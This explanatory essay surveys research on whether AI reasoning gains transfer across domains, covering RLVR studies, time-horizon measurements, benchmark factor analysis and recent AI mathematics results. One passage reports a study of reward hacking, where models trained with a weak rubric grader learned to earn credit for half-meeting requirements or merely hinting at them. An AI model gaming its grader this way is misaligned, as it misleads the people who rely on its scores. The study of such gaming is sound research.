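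Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that public models lacked the full set of ingredients. They could recognize that an idea made no sense, but the correction lasted only as long as the conversation, whereas a person stops believing the idea and a scientific community takes it out of the textbooks. His remark that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture on its own was soon out of date, as he had warned it might be, but the question about discernment is still useful. If training with a checker teaches a model to recognize good reasoning in general, the model can use that skill in domains without one, but if it teaches the model only what gets past the checker, each new domain will need its own checker.

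### From mathematics to everything else

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. They trained one copy on mathematics problems with RLVR and another to imitate a larger model's correct worked solutions to the same problems. The scores below are percentages.

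| Test | Before | RLVR on mathematics | Imitation on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| MATH500 (easier mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
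| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (recognizing false statements) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

RLVR on mathematics helped with science and programming, made little difference to medicine or following instructions, and did no harm. Imitation made the model much worse at several things. Huan and colleagues found that RLVR changed the model's internal activity less than imitation did, which may be why the model forgot less with RLVR.

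The planning result is more doubtful. ACPBench consists of yes/no and multiple-choice questions, so a score of 10.7% is worse than guessing. The untrained model probably failed to answer in the expected form, and either kind of training fixed that. ACPBench has a large effect on the paper's summary measure, the Transferability Index, which is the average relative gain outside mathematics divided by the average relative gain within it, times 100. The scores in the table and on the two remaining mathematics tests give an index of about 84 for other kinds of reasoning (the paper prints 79.6), but only about 15 without ACPBench.

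The contrast between RLVR and imitation has not held up well either. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang et al., 2026) repeated the imitation experiment on the same base model and again found little transfer after one pass through the data. Over longer training, however, scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended well above where they had started. Earlier researchers had stopped training during the dip. After eight passes through 20,480 worked solutions, the model's scores had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% in graduate-level science.

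Another experiment by Ren and colleagues gives the strongest support for a shared core. They trained the model on Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine a few given numbers into a target number. The worked examples contain hardly any mathematical knowledge. They consist of trying a combination, seeing that it fails, backing up and trying another. The model's AIME score rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, its programming score from 37.5% to 43.8%, and its science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. It got slightly worse at following instructions. When the researchers instead trained it on real mathematics solutions with the exploratory reasoning removed, its AIME score reached only 17.0%.

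So at least some of what transfers is a way of working, which is close to Soares's idea that very different tasks teach the same lessons. But a model needs some reasoning ability already to benefit from those lessons. Training on Countdown barely improved mathematics in InternLM2.5-20B, a bigger model that was weaker at reasoning. In the main experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same mathematics data hardly improved or got worse, and mostly learned to write long answers.

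### Between other domains

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four domains, including mathematics, and tested every copy on all four. The logic problems are about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the puzzles are of 36 types. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

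| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

In one experiment, every kind of training improved a model's mathematics, but training on mathematics improved other skills much less. A model trained on knights and knaves logic puzzles improved at mathematics nearly as much as one trained on mathematics. Only logic training made a model good at logic, raising its score from 21% to 98%. AI's most impressive results are in mathematics, so one might have expected mathematical training to help more in other domains.

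Cheng and colleagues had found the same pattern with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other domains. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, reading tables and predicting a program's output only when trained on those tasks. Training on other domains also raised scores less on hard tests than on easy ones in the same domain, and barely raised them on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both teams suggest that models improve easily in the domains that were most common in their training data before RLVR began.

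In Cheng and colleagues' paper, Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME and 0.5% on zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house from a list of clues. Cheng and colleagues' own model, trained on all six domains, scored 34.9% on AIME and 45.2% on the puzzles. The 0.5% probably overstates Open-Reasoner-Zero's weakness at the puzzles. The test gives partial credit, and random guesses would usually put someone in the right house, so the model must often have failed to give an answer in the required form.

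Training can also damage existing skills. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When they trained on mathematics first, the science score ended at 40.8%. Cheng and colleagues mixed all six domains from the start and got results about as good as separate training for each, so a lab can avoid much of this damage, but only for the domains it includes in the mixture.

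Gains from reinforcement learning transfer less well to professional work. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the models improved by 2.9 percentage points in the domains they were trained on and got 3.2 points worse elsewhere. Results outside the training domains ranged from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 24, with 12 of the 18 models getting worse. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems in mathematics, programming, or a mixture of other subjects. Training on mathematics improved programming, but training on either mathematics or programming made the model worse at questions on law, finance and medicine. Even training on the other subjects, which improved mathematics, didn't help with the legal, financial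 and medical questions.

Training on games may transfer a little more widely. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to choose moves in 100 games drawn as grids of text characters. They then tested it on 3,100 written problems from Reasoning Gym, which covers subjects such as algebra, geometry and graphs. Its accuracy rose from 56.0% to 63.5%. The same amount of training on mathematics problems raised accuracy slightly less, to 62.3%, and training on programming problems raised it to 59.0%. But Reasoning Gym itself includes games and grid puzzles, and the changes on competition mathematics and real software repairs were inconclusive.

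### New skill or old skill made usable

Most of these experiments start from a base model, which has been trained on a great deal of text but is bad at answering test questions in the expected format. It may write too much, stop early or put its answer in the wrong place. Training on almost anything fixes these problems, so a higher score can look like transfer even when the model has learned no new reasoning.

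Test settings can change a model's score a lot. Yang and colleagues recorded about 40% on MATH500 for Qwen3-4B-Base at the start of training. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested the same model on the same problems with different settings and got 71.6%. None of Yang and colleagues' four models scored that high, even at the end of the training runs in the table. Most of those gains in mathematics could therefore come from recovering an ability the model already had. The science gains may not show new ability either. The model trained on mathematics rose from 10.7% to 19.6% on GPQA, but both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

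*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) suggests how much improvement remains when this effect is absent. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested it on ordinary mathematics problems. Its score rose from 13% to 65% on MATH500, where the untrained model often got the format wrong. On GSM8K, school word problems that the model already answered in the right format, its score rose from 83% to 88%. That five-point gain is real, though the high starting score limited how large it could be, and the transfer was from one kind of mathematics to another.

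Another possibility is that the model could already reason its way to the answer but rarely did. Researchers look for this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem once in 50 tries has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@64 of 73%. Training that only makes rare successes common will therefore raise pass@1 much more than pass@64.

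On AIME, Cheng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model did better than its base model when given a few attempts, but the base model caught up at 64 attempts. On zebra puzzles, the base model did not catch up. RLVR seems to have drawn out existing skill in mathematics and taught the model something new in logic. This would explain why mathematics improves after training on any domain, while logic needs training on logic.

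At least some transfer is real. When Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH500, formatting accounted for only 1.8 points of the base model's failures. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% after any of four kinds of training, including one for which no mathematics problems were deliberately selected. In their experiment, the trained models also kept their advantage on AIME up to 32 attempts.

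Different starting models may also explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Huan, Yang and Ren began with base models and found substantial transfer. Hu and colleagues' controlled experiment began with a model that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and they found that mathematics training did not improve its performance in law or medicine. The habits that transfer most easily, such as checking one's work, may help only the first time a model learns them. No one has tested this explanation by running the same experiment from both starting points, and the models also differed in size.

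### Training without an exact check

If transfer is limited, labs can still train models in the weak domains directly, provided they find a way to score the answers. One way is to use a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's preferences between answers. It can score any answer without a reference solution.

Yin and colleagues separated the effect of the scoring from that of the questions. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 questions each, using the same procedure for every copy. The last column of the table gives scores on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model picks the tested model's answers to open-ended requests over those of a fixed competitor.

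| Questions | Scoring | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Exact check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The model trained on conversation became about as good at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics, though it did slightly worse on the hardest competition problems (11.7% versus 14.3% on AIME). Mathematics training made the other model much better at open-ended requests, but it still scored half as high on them as the model trained on conversation. A run with 46 times as many verifiable questions did no better on open-ended requests. A different judge scored every model lower but ranked them in the same order.

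This is more transfer than we would expect if the skills were entirely separate, but it has a definite limit. Part of the gain may also come from outside the model, because a reward model that scores correct answers higher provides some information about which answers are correct.

Another way to score open-ended work is with a rubric, a list of specific requirements that a grader model checks one at a time. A rubric for medical advice might require the answer to mention a dangerous side effect and to recommend seeing a doctor within a day. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that training with rubrics helped models follow complicated instructions, and that the gains carried over to unfamiliar agent tasks. Rubrics can also help in mathematics by penalizing nonsensical reasoning that reaches the right answer, which an exact check would reward.

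The grader then becomes the weak point. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with one grader and had three stronger models from other companies or families judge the results. With a weak grader, scores rose a great deal in training, but the stronger judges saw less improvement. The models had learned to get credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, or for hinting at something the rubric required them to state. A better grader reduced this but didn't end it. Judges that did not use the rubric found that the answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and worse overall.

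Model graders will probably let labs raise many of the scores that stay low after training with exact checks. A lab that writes rubrics for a thousand kinds of work may end up with a model whose abilities are much more even, but the improvement would come from training in each domain rather than from transfer between domains.

### Is there a shared core?

Transfer is strongest into mathematics, programming and science, the subjects already most common in models' training text. It is weak into unfamiliar logic puzzles and partial into open-ended conversation. Transfer from mathematics and programming into law, finance and medicine is absent or negative. This pattern doesn't look like a core of general skill that makes a model good at everything once training has built it. It doesn't look like a collection of unrelated tricks either, because a trick for reaching 24 with four numbers shouldn't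 help with graduate-level science.

A small core would fit the results better. Working in steps, checking, and abandoning a failed approach are useful almost everywhere, and models carry these habits from one domain to another. But these habits alone are not enough to produce a good legal argument. A person with the same habits can find out what else the job requires, which is why Byrnes emphasizes discernment and accumulation so heavily. The experiments hardly test that ability, because the model's weights are fixed after training and it is tested only then.

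These controlled experiments also used small models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and at most tens of thousands of problems, far less than a leading lab uses. Soares predicts strong transfer only after a system gets close enough to the core, and a 4-billion-parameter model could easily be too far away. If he is right, transfer should increase as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues found such an increase between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, but Hu and colleagues compared published models of different sizes and found that the larger ones gained mainly in the domains they were trained on. Whether transfer increases with capability matters more to the prediction than the average amount of transfer, and experiments at this scale can't settle it.

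## Are the gaps closing together or one domain at a time?

If transfer between domains increases as models become more capable, models should be catching up in their weak domains, including those nobody trained them for. Plenty of figures show how fast models are improving in different domains, but whether they show a gap closing depends on the unit of measurement.

Suppose a model can manage programming tasks that take a person an hour, but in another domain it can only manage tasks that take 36 seconds, 100 times shorter. Suppose also that the manageable length doubles every 7 months in both domains. The weak domain needs log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings to reach programming's current level, which take about 46 months. By then the model can do 100-hour programming tasks, so the weak domain is still 46 months behind. The ratio stays at 100, while the absolute gap grows from 59 minutes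 to 99 hours.

Now give the model a test in each domain, with every task one hour long. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, estimates the chance of success with this formula:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average *β* of about 0.6 for software tasks, so each doubling of *h* multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. If *β* is 0.6 in both domains, the scores change as follows.

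| Month | *h*, strong domain | *h*, weak domain | Score, strong domain | Score, weak domain | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 36 seconds | 50% | 2% | 48 |
| 23 | 10 hours | 6 minutes | 88% | 12% | 76 |
| 46 | 100 hours | 1 hour | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| 93 | 10,000 hours | 100 hours | 99.97% | 98% | 2 |

The gap in scores widens and then almost disappears, although both domains improve at the same rate throughout. Anyone who saw only the last two rows would think the weak domain had caught up. Faster progress also shortens the lag without changing the ratio. If both domains doubled every 4 months, the lag would be 27 months.

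The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, so none of these units is the true one. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. A ratio of task lengths at least has a plain meaning, and a percentage shows how near a model is to handling the tasks in one particular test. A gap can shrink by one measure while growing by the other, so it helps to have both.

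### Software

METR calls *h* a model's *time horizon*, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the average time of those who succeed is the task's length. METR then runs each model six times on every task and finds the length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

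The horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), according to *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Over the whole period since 2019, the horizon doubled every 196 days, according to METR (2026). Since 2024 it has doubled every 109 days on METR's original tasks and every 89 days on a larger set.

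In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing that month that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for its horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all of the tasks and few were very long. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

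The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, including those for tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Even within software, the same proportional increase in task length may not always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are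 tenfold increases. If other domains have a similar flat stretch, a weak domain could catch up quickly for a while and then slow down, even if models kept improving at the same rate.

METR's tasks are also the kind that models learn most easily, since a program can score almost all of them. A November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the exponential trend continued on tasks with automatic checks. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

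METR rates newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar." This is an improvement, but the result is still weak, and two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a growth rate. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

The gap is larger on companies' own work. The November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their staff gave to AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where the essay adjusted the figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The essay estimates that METR's tests would give the same models horizons 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. It also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly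 between June and October than the benchmark trend implies, so the gap between benchmarks and everyday work was widening.

Part of that gap arises because METR times professionals who know nothing about the project, and a task that takes them two hours might take a regular employee a small fraction of that. The essay estimates that this accounts for up to a factor of ten, which would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The benchmark side of the comparison is extrapolated from general scores rather than measured, and five months is a short period for comparing growth rates. Still, the direction of the gap agrees with METR's finding that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

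### Computer use, driving and robots

METR's July 2025 study extended the method to other domains, using nine existing benchmarks. Horizons in programming, competition mathematics and science questions ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, but doubled at a similar rate. This is the steady lag described in the worked example. METR estimated the lag at about two years, which is consistent with a doubling time of 4 months, since 4 × log₂(40) is about 21 months and 4 × log₂(100) is about 27.

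METR had too few domains with short horizons to know whether they would catch up or stagnate. Computer use is a good domain for checking what happened next. The OSWorld benchmark consists of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. People succeed at roughly 73% of them, and the best systems at the time succeeded at a little over 40%. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reported an AI success rate of 66.3%, up from about 12% in the earliest results it gives.

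The gap had nearly closed in percentage scores, but it still looked large in time horizons. If every OSWorld task took the median time, METR's formula would turn a score of 66.3% into a horizon of four to six minutes, depending on whether one adjusts for the tasks that people fail. Opus 4.6 had a software horizon of about 12 hours at around the same time, more than 100 times longer. The calculation is crude, and a test made up of two-minute tasks can't show whether a model could complete an hour-long one. But the result gives no sign that the earlier 40- to 100-fold gap had shrunk.

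The cause of the failures also matters. The benchmark's creators had traced 75% of failures in their sample to inaccurate mouse clicks. If a model knows what to do but misses the button, better aim makes its existing knowledge usable all at once, much as Krakovna and colleagues suggested for a single missing skill. Poor aim would not explain the equally short horizons on WebArena, where models could read the page's text.

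Driving is the clearest case of a domain falling behind. METR estimated that how long Tesla's self-driving system goes between failures doubled at a rate of 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. A software horizon that doubles every 4 months grows 32-fold in that time, so its ratio to the driving figure grows 16-fold.

Yet driving is one of the few physical skills that companies already sell at scale. Waymo's driverless cars made about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities in 2025, and the Chinese service Apollo Go completed 11 million rides that year, up 175%, according to Stanford HAI. The services run mostly in good weather, and remote staff can take over. An AI skill can fall further behind software skills every year and still become good enough to be useful, because the difficulty of a task such as driving across a city stays roughly the same. These systems were built specifically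 for driving, so their success is little evidence that general ability is reaching the physical world.

Robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks in the AI Index 2026, compared with 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The difference partly reflects how much easier a predictable setting is, but the tasks also differ. The October 2026 robot trials of GPT-6 Astra used yet another set of tasks. Because none of these three tests was repeated, they don't show a trend that we could compare with other domains.

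### Freelance projects, new puzzles and long-running work

The fastest large rise on work that clients pay for has been on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as what a human professional delivered. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

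The odds of success rose about 27-fold between those two dates. With METR's slope of 0.6, this would be five or six doublings of the horizon in 13 months, a little faster than in software. That slope may not apply here, because METR found that the price of a job barely predicted whether an AI would succeed at it on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, and nobody has published the corresponding curve for the index. Still, it is hard to describe a domain that improved this much as left behind. But a wide gap remains within each model. Astra solves nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier but only about a fifth of the freelance projects.

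Models improved even more completely on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet designed to be easy for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well below the human average on the original version, but *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached nearly 100% on it by March 2026. Chollet expected the second version to be much harder to game, but models were advancing rapidly on it too. GPT-6 Astra has since nearly solved the third, which uses interactive environments.

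Each new version reopened a gap that had apparently closed on the last one, which suggests that labs were partly learning the test. But models probably wouldn't have mastered three versions so quickly if they had needed to relearn the ability from scratch for each one. The same essay reports that models also caught up on SimpleBench, a set of common-sense questions on which o1 had scored about half as well as advanced high-school students. The best models were at human level by March 2026.

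Long-running work exposes other weaknesses. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude found suppliers for odd requests, but customers talked it into discounts, it sold some goods below cost, and the shop lost money. Newer Claude models with better tools did much better in a second phase later that year. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also got stuck partway through Pokémon Red, while Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 with help from software that gave it map information. Performance improved quickly in both cases, partly because of the tools around the models.

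A more technical test from early 2026 gave models ten hours and one graphics processor to improve small open models by further training. Opus 4.6 raised the small models' average benchmark score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Google's and Alibaba's own versions, trained with far greater resources, averaged 51.1%.

Reliability matters more as a job gets longer. If a job has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the whole job succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A model that gets 98.6% of steps right has an even chance of finishing 50 steps. Raising that to 99.3% doubles the length to about 100 steps, even though the gain would barely show on a short test. But a model can become more accurate on average and still vary from one attempt to the next. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* describes tests on a benchmark of general assistant tasks in which newer models were much more accurate. Their results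 also became more consistent across attempts, though this improved more slowly than accuracy, and the steps they took and the costs they ran up varied as much as before.

Models' recall within a task can also get worse as the text gets longer. On a test of finding particular passages in a long text, GPT-5.4 fell from 97.3% on short texts to 36.6% on texts of half a million to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The newest Claude models of the time did much better, so this looks more like a difference between labs than a limit all models share.

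### Do abilities rise together across models?

So far the comparison has followed the best model in each domain. Another approach is to take many models and check whether those that do well on one test also do well on others. *Principal component analysis* starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. It finds a weight for each test such that the weighted sum of the scores spreads the models out as widely as possible. This sum is the first component. The analysis then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

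When scores on the tests rise and fall together, the first component explains most of the variation and represents a *common factor*. No component explains much if the tests have nothing in common. If *n* tests all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the first component's share of the variation is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For 20 tests, that is 5% when *r* is zero and about 52% when *r* is 0.5.

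Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* did this with benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and similar, from 0.30 for graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems, so it is roughly an average of all the benchmarks. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories, so a model's rank on a programming test is nearly as good a guide to its rank on a mathematics test as to its rank on another programming test.

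The second component was only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. It gives positive weight to tests in which a model uses software or does office work, and negative weight to video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, while GPT-5 was among the lowest. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's decision to focus on coding agents. The remaining components looked like noise.

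*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts models and tests on a single scale, even when a model has taken only a few of the tests. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. This works because tests overlap. When some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, so models that took only the old test can be compared with models that took only the new one. Epoch AI now uses this method with 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

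The single scale also predicts results outside the tests that went into it. Ho and colleagues found that it fitted METR's time horizons better than individual benchmarks typically did. Capability estimates from single benchmarks explained a median of 62% of the variation in horizons. However, the scale's largest errors in predicting particular tests formed patterns, which again suggests a smaller second dimension of ability.

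A common factor of this size could reflect a general core, but it would also appear if the skills were completely separate and the labs improved all of them every year. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated across children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. Teaching children new words doesn't make them taller, and the correlation is much weaker among children of the same age.

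The effect can be large. Suppose that a model's score on each test is the sum of a general level for its year and a part that belongs to that test alone, with nothing transferring between tests. If the general level has variance *V* and the separate part has variance *S*, the correlation between any two tests is *V*/(*V* + *S*). Among models from several different years, *V* might be 9 and *S* 3, which gives a correlation of 0.75, about what Epoch AI found. Among models from the same few months, *V* might be 1, and the correlation drops to 0.25. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

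Scores in different domains can rise together for reasons other than a growing core of general skill. Newer models are trained with more computing power, more text and images, and more practice problems, and more staff work on whatever the last model did badly. A developer that buys data for law, medicine and spreadsheets in the same year will see all three scores go up together. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores from those of the most similar entries, which may make the domains seem to move together slightly more than they do.

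Epoch AI calls the two possibilities the "deep" world and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, and developers work on many at once because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, and the labs' heavy spending on specialized training as somewhat stronger evidence. If progress in mathematics carried over to other fields by itself, labs would have less reason to pay for separate training in each industry, though they might still do it to get the same gains a little sooner.

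A better test would compare models with different training while holding the date and computing power fixed. The transfer experiments do this with small models and show a modest core with large differences between domains. The clock results are a similar natural experiment, since models with nearly equal user ratings differed greatly in how many clocks they could read.

A common factor also doesn't make a model's abilities any less uneven. Correlation measures how similarly models rank on different tests, regardless of how hard the tests are. If every model scored 40 points lower on household chores than on mathematics, the correlation would be perfect, but every model would still have a 40-point gap. Almost all of Epoch AI's benchmarks test things one can do at a computer, so they couldn't reveal a separate dimension of physical ability, however large.

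### The verdict in each domain

In some domains, the models' weaknesses have disappeared, at least on the tests that made them famous, while in others they persist or are growing relative to the models' strongest skills.

| Domain | Measure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar puzzles (ARC-AGI) | Score | Closed on the original and third versions |
| Common-sense questions (SimpleBench) | Score | Closed |
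| Analog clocks | Score compared with people | Closing |
| Freelance projects | Share as good as a professional's | Closing fast, from a very low start |
| Short computer tasks | Score compared with people | Nearly closed |
| Short computer tasks | Time horizon compared with software | Lagging at a steady distance, as far as a rough estimate can show |
| Designing evaluations | METR staff's ratings | Closing, at an unknown rate |
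| Everyday tasks at AI labs | Time horizon compared with benchmarks | Probably falling behind |
| Driving | Time between failures compared with software horizon | Falling behind, though already in commercial use |
| Household robots | Share of tasks completed | Unknown, for lack of a repeated test |

Most of the gaps that have closed or are closing are in domains with a public test whose answers a program can check. We would expect this if labs were removing weaknesses one at a time, starting with the most visible and the easiest to score. The freelance projects fit that explanation less well, because they are varied and are judged on whether the work is as good as a professional's, which no simple program can check. Labs could have bought training data for that kind of work too, or used graders with rubrics, but the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on these projects in 13 months is the best sign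 in these figures that ability is spreading beyond the domains with exact checks.

The gaps are still closing at different times. Models solved the puzzles first, and in late 2026 the best model delivers professional-quality work on fewer than half of the freelance projects. At the labs, models reach 80% reliability only on tasks of a few minutes. Where domains improve at the same rate, the lag between them persists unless that rate increases. If horizons double every 7 months, a domain whose horizon is a hundredth as long lags by almost four years. If horizons in every domain doubled every month, the lag would be less than seven months.

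## Was the leap in mathematics a sharp turn in one domain?

AI has improved faster in mathematics than in almost anything else. In July 2025 the best models could win a gold medal in a contest for high-school students. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. If a sharp turn can happen inside a single domain, mathematics is the best place to look for one.

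### Sixteen months

The contest was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where several models solved five of the six problems. One of them, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI, earned 35 of the 42 points without tools or internet access. Few mathematicians had expected such results so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that prediction markets had put the chance of AI gold by the end of the year below 20%.

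In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked at the time whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." He noted that contest problems have known answers and that students spend an average of an hour and a half on each, while research takes months or years.

OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, and a suitably scaled grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that the count could never grow much faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The construction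 uses ideas from algebraic number theory that specialists knew well but had not expected to matter in plane geometry.

In July, Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was that if a map built from polynomials can be undone near every point, a single polynomial map undoes it everywhere. On August 1, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade. OpenAI said finding them cost roughly $2,000 in tokens.

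In September the effort got much bigger. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could speed up without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that it can. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens, which would cost $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model.

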